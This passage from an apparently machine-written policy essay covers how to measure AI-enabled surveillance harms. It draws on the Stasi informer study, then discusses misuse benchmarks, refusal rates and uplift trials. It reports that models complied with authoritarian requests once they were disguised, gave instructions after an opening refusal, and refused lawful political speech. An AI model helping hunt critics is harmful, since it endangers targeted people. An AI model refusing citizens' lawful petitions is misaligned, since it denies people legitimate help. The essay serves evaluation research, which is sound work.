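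The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already more rebellious or richer, so a simple comparison of counties could have been misleading. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which had the same laws and similar economies. East Germany's central government decided almost everything, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting more, they predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district.

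A survey that began in East Germany in June 1990 provided the outcomes. It followed the same people for up to 20 years, and the economists classified them by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved. On average, 38 people in every 10,000 were informers who actively spied. One standard deviation more meant another 14. For the average resident, that increase had these effects:

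| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.098 standard deviations |
| Reciprocity, which predicts cooperation | −0.183 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Share of time unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Monthly income of those in work | −€84, or about 5.6% |
| Education | −0.28 years |

Without the border comparison, the economists would have found the opposite result for trust. Across all counties, people who had lived among more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The results barely changed when the economists accounted for the number of political arrests. This suggests that much of the damage came from the spying itself rather than the arrests, so a database of political prisoners would have missed it.

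A loss of €84 a month is about €1,000 a year, or roughly €1 billion a year across a million workers. That is close to the amount of property damage from a single incident that California's law treats as catastrophic. Lichter and colleagues also estimate that the Stasi could explain up to around 50% of the income gap between East and West Germany. That estimate is much weaker because it requires guessing what would have happened with no informers, and every county they studied had some.

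They also doubt that the effects on trust between neighbours would be as large today, since a government that reads phone records relies less on people informing on their neighbours. Trust in institutions could still suffer. Researchers could apply the same design to AI surveillance wherever one region gets a system before the region next to it, if a survey starts early enough.

Lichter and colleagues got honest answers partly because the Stasi no longer existed. Someone who fears the police may also fear the interviewer, so a survey can miss the chilling effect where it is strongest. A list experiment partly solves this. Researchers give half of the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I have stopped posting about politics". They ask only how many are true, so nobody has to admit to having stopped. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of people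 have stopped posting.

### Counting each harm once

Only the harm that AI adds should count against it. If a security service jails 1,000 people with the help of a model and would have jailed 700 without it, the model's share is 300. If the service would have jailed 5,000 without it, the model has reduced the number of prisoners, though it may not have reduced the fear.

The calculation is harder for a single company. Suppose five companies sell equally good tools, and the service would have switched to another if one had refused. Each company can say that its tool added nothing, although the five together led to 300 people being jailed. A regulator should therefore estimate the effect of the technology as a whole and divide responsibility according to each company's share of the work. A company deciding whether to refuse one customer has a reason to ask what its own tool would add, but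 the answer doesn't measure the total harm.

A total can also count the same harm twice. In the Stasi study, when Lichter and colleagues compared people with similar levels of trust and political engagement, the estimated income loss fell from about 5.7% to 4.2% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the lost income therefore probably resulted from the lost trust, and adding both losses would count that part twice. One activist may also appear in a company's threat report, a press freedom database and a court record, so compilers have to match names before they add up the victims.

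Many victims appear on no list, but if two groups have compiled lists independently, statisticians can estimate how many people are missing from both. Suppose lawyers have recorded 200 detainees, a families' association has recorded 150, and 30 names appear on both lists. The lawyers found 30 of the association's 150, or one in five, so their 200 are probably about one in five of all detainees, which makes the total about 1,000. The estimate is too low if the same well-known people tend to reach both lists. That is likely here, because cheaper targeting adds the least known victims.

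### Putting freedom and deaths on one scale

HSE notes that regulators have no agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an old person's, or a death from cancer with a quicker one. Lost freedom is even harder to weigh. Health economists already compare illnesses by how much of a year of healthy life each takes away, and they could treat a year in prison the same way. If a year in prison counts as half a year of lost life, 300 people jailed for four years lose a total of 600 years, as much as 15 people who each die 40 years early.

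This works tolerably for prison, but not for a protest that never happened. When nobody books the buses, the schoolteacher's neighbours each lose little, but together they lose the means to change their government. The value of that depends on what they would have done with it. A single exchange rate could also give a better combined score to a government that kills fewer people because nobody dares to protest, which is the mistake Dragu and Lupu warn against.

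It is probably best to report deaths, injuries, years in detention, people threatened and people who gave up political activity in separate columns. When a limited budget forces a choice between reducing one kind of harm and another, analysts can calculate the weight at which the better option changes, as with b = 1.83. Suppose one safeguard would prevent 10 deaths and another would keep 500 people from abandoning politics, at the same cost. The second is better if abandoning politics is more than one-fiftieth as bad as dying. People will disagree about that fraction, but the calculation shows that the choice depends on it.

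### What current tests measure

Most published tests of AI misuse measure whether a model will help, but not how useful its help is. AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, includes harassment among many kinds of misuse. Hussain (2026) points out in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* that neither AgentHarm nor HarmBench, another common test, treats surveillance as a separate harm.

Hussain's study tested ChatGPT's public website with 55 plainly worded requests between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven kinds of surveillance work, one of which was profiling, locating or unmasking individuals. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of them, or 60%. Some answers opened with a refusal but then gave detailed instructions, so software that only checks for a refusal could score them as safe.

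The 60% applies to this set of requests, not to ChatGPT's help with surveillance in general. Hussain refined the requests by trying them on ChatGPT, and some, such as building a face recognition system for several cameras, could be ordinary engineering jobs. SocialHarmBench, whose 585 requests also cover surveillance, leaves out anything that might be innocent. This makes its scores easier to interpret but excludes the kind of request that got through in Anthropic's cases, such as translating a conversation.

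Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval* describes political scientist Andrew Hall's test of whether leading models resist authoritarian requests. Some refused when Hall asked directly, but all complied when he put the same request in a less obvious form. According to Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax*, in a later round with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, refused none.

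In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show why more refusals are not always better. They tested ten models on 96 requests adapted from Hall's, in English, Chinese and French. They then wrote a second set from citizens' point of view, asking for help with lawful, non-violent politics, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each of these came in versions that were identical except that the cities and government were Chinese, foreign or fictional.

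Models developed in China refused the version of a request set in China much more often. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. In Chinese, they tended to change the subject rather than refuse outright. It is less certain that Chinese models are stricter than American ones about politics in particular. The gap between their refusal rates was about 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests, but this difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out two permissive American models. The comparison between versions of the same request is much stronger evidence because only the place changes.

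The schoolteacher might ask such a model to help her write the call to march, and it would probably refuse. A simple refusal rate would count this as good behaviour. American models may share the problem in a milder form. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments in countries that permit such criticism, and 34% where the government is repressive and people most need the help.

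Questionnaires can't replace realistic tasks. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. Every model agreed substantially with authoritarian statements on psychological scales, but the models expressed such views much less in realistic tasks. Tests also become less reliable over time, because companies can train their models on the questions. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) avoids this by adding new examples from real propaganda campaigns every week. Most of the 17 models it tested would help with such campaigns at least some of the time. Nobody seems to run a test like this for threats against individuals.

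### Measures that track the cost per target

A test of targeted coercion should measure how much less an actor spends to reach one person. Anthropic's evaluations come closest, since they use invented people whose identities the testers know and compare how long a model takes with how long an analyst would spend reading. Four more measures would make the results more useful.

The cost per correctly identified person should include failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the answers. At $2 an attempt, Lermen and colleagues' agent cost about $3 per correct name. If a clerk paid $30 an hour takes ten minutes to check each name the agent proposed, right or wrong, the checking adds about $5.50 per correct name. Most of the cost is then human labour again, and a model that makes fewer mistakes could save more money than a cheaper one.

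**The ratio of wrong names to right ones** was about one to nine for the same agent, but it can exceed 100 to one in a search of a whole population, where the base rate is far lower. Testers should publish the share of real targets a model finds and the share of innocent people it flags, so that others can work out the ratio for any base rate.

**People handled per analyst per day.** Based on reading time alone, a model can process about forty times as many of Anthropic's cases in a day as an analyst can. But if a person has to spend 15 minutes reviewing each result, an analyst with the model handles 32 cases a day instead of about three, only a tenfold increase. The test should hold the error rate constant with and without the model, because an analyst who approves everything can handle any number of cases.

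Testers should measure refusals across languages and phrasings, and pair each request from someone hunting a critic with a matching request from the critic. If one model refuses 90% of the hunter's requests and 40% of the critic's, and another refuses 70% and 5%, a single refusal rate would favour the first, though it is not obvious which is safer. An average refusal rate also understates the risk from a user who keeps trying. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting an answer. Testers should therefore report results for the worst language and the worst phrasing along with the average.

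None of these measures shows uplift, which needs a controlled trial. Testers could ask volunteers to identify and locate the same targets, randomly assigning each to use ordinary search engines, the best open-weight model or the model under test. Graders who didn't know which tool a volunteer had used would count right and wrong names per hour. Comparing the tested model with search engines would measure what AI adds. Comparing it with the open-weight model would measure what a company would achieve by restricting its own model, which may be much less.

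Such a trial needs more people than one might expect, because investigators vary so much in skill. If each volunteer gets ten targets and scores have a standard deviation of two, a trial would need about 16 people per group for a good chance of detecting an improvement of two targets, and about 64 per group for an improvement of one. A company that spends billions on training can afford a trial of either size.

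The targets have to be invented people or volunteers. A volunteer can't consent for a sister whose posts reveal where the volunteer lives. Invented people avoid this problem but tend to leave tidier traces than real ones. A reasonable compromise is to use volunteers who post on accounts created for the trial, and to stop once the searchers have submitted a location, so that no one practises contacting a target.

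### Figures companies could publish

Trials only show what people could do with a model. To measure what people have done, AI companies could publish yearly totals from their existing investigations of accounts that track or threaten people. The most useful reports would give the number of accounts closed for targeting individuals, the kind of actor behind them, how many people they had profiled and in which countries, the time from first misuse to closure, and how many victims the company warned. Totals for each kind of actor would show whether small groups are taking up a practice that once required a government ministry.

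A rising number of account closures could mean more abuse or better detection. To tell the two apart, a company could have software check a random sample of conversations. If the software finds 20 attempts to hunt or intimidate someone in a million conversations, the true rate is probably between 12 and 31 per million. At a billion conversations a week, the company would expect roughly 20,000 such attempts, which it could compare with the number its investigators caught.

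Random checks are a form of surveillance, so the software should report only totals unless it finds a serious threat to someone. Companies also need to share the identities of closed accounts with one another or with a regulator, because an operator who uses three companies' models would otherwise be counted as three. Even then, the figures would not include anyone who runs an open-weight model privately.

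### The same skills find missing people

Someone who can locate a dissident from a photograph can also locate a kidnapped child or the site of a massacre, as Bellingcat's investigators do, so a test of skill can't separate harmful uses from beneficial ones. A high score in a trial is therefore a reason to watch how customers use the model, not to remove the ability. The trial should also report the benefits, for instance by including simulated missing-person cases.

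Searching for a missing person and searching for a security service's targets differ more in the requests than in the skills needed. A search for a missing person usually starts with one name, a worried family and a police report, while a security service more often starts with a list of names or with an opinion whose holders it wants to identify. But a violent husband whose wife has fled can also describe her as missing. In Britain the police do not normally tell relatives where a missing adult is if she asks them not to. An AI company could follow the same rule by letting its models help an accredited charity find someone while withholding the location from the person who requested the search.

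### Whether to publish the tests

Abusers can use a published ranking to find the model that complies most readily, and they may learn what to ask from a published test method. The ranking seems to add little risk, because a security service can try ten models in an afternoon. The people it targets, and the politicians who might protect them, can't do that, so they depend on published results.

Publishing test results may also push companies to improve. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of whether models would argue for things like terrorism. The newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Two of the three companies improved, but the test can't show that publicity was the reason, and publicity evidently wasn't enough to make Google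 improve.

The second worry is stronger, particularly for prompts that worked and for records of how a successful searcher found somebody. Testers can publish the scores, categories and design, and give the rest only to the companies and regulators. Keeping the questions secret also makes the scores more reliable, because companies can't train on the questions.

### Whether small harms crowd out large ones

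A company that counts every threat and arrest will have a long, precise list of small harms but only a vague estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Managers tend to work on what they can count, so a weekly total of harassed journalists could draw staff away from preventing a pandemic, which gives them nothing to count before it happens.

Separate budgets would reduce this risk, as would keeping small harms out of the rules on whether a company may release a model. Some of the work also serves both purposes, because investigators use much the same monitoring to spot a security service building a tool for hunting critics as they do to look for people seeking pathogens.

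Counting all harms on one scale need not favour the small ones either. At a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, a pandemic that kills 10 million people averages 10,000 deaths a year, which outweighs the 3,000 single killings even with b = 1. At 1 in 100,000 it averages 100 deaths a year, and the killings weigh 30 times more. Nobody can measure the true chance, so whoever divides the budget has to state their own estimate. Under a casualty threshold they can avoid giving one, because the killings count as zero whatever the chance of a pandemic.
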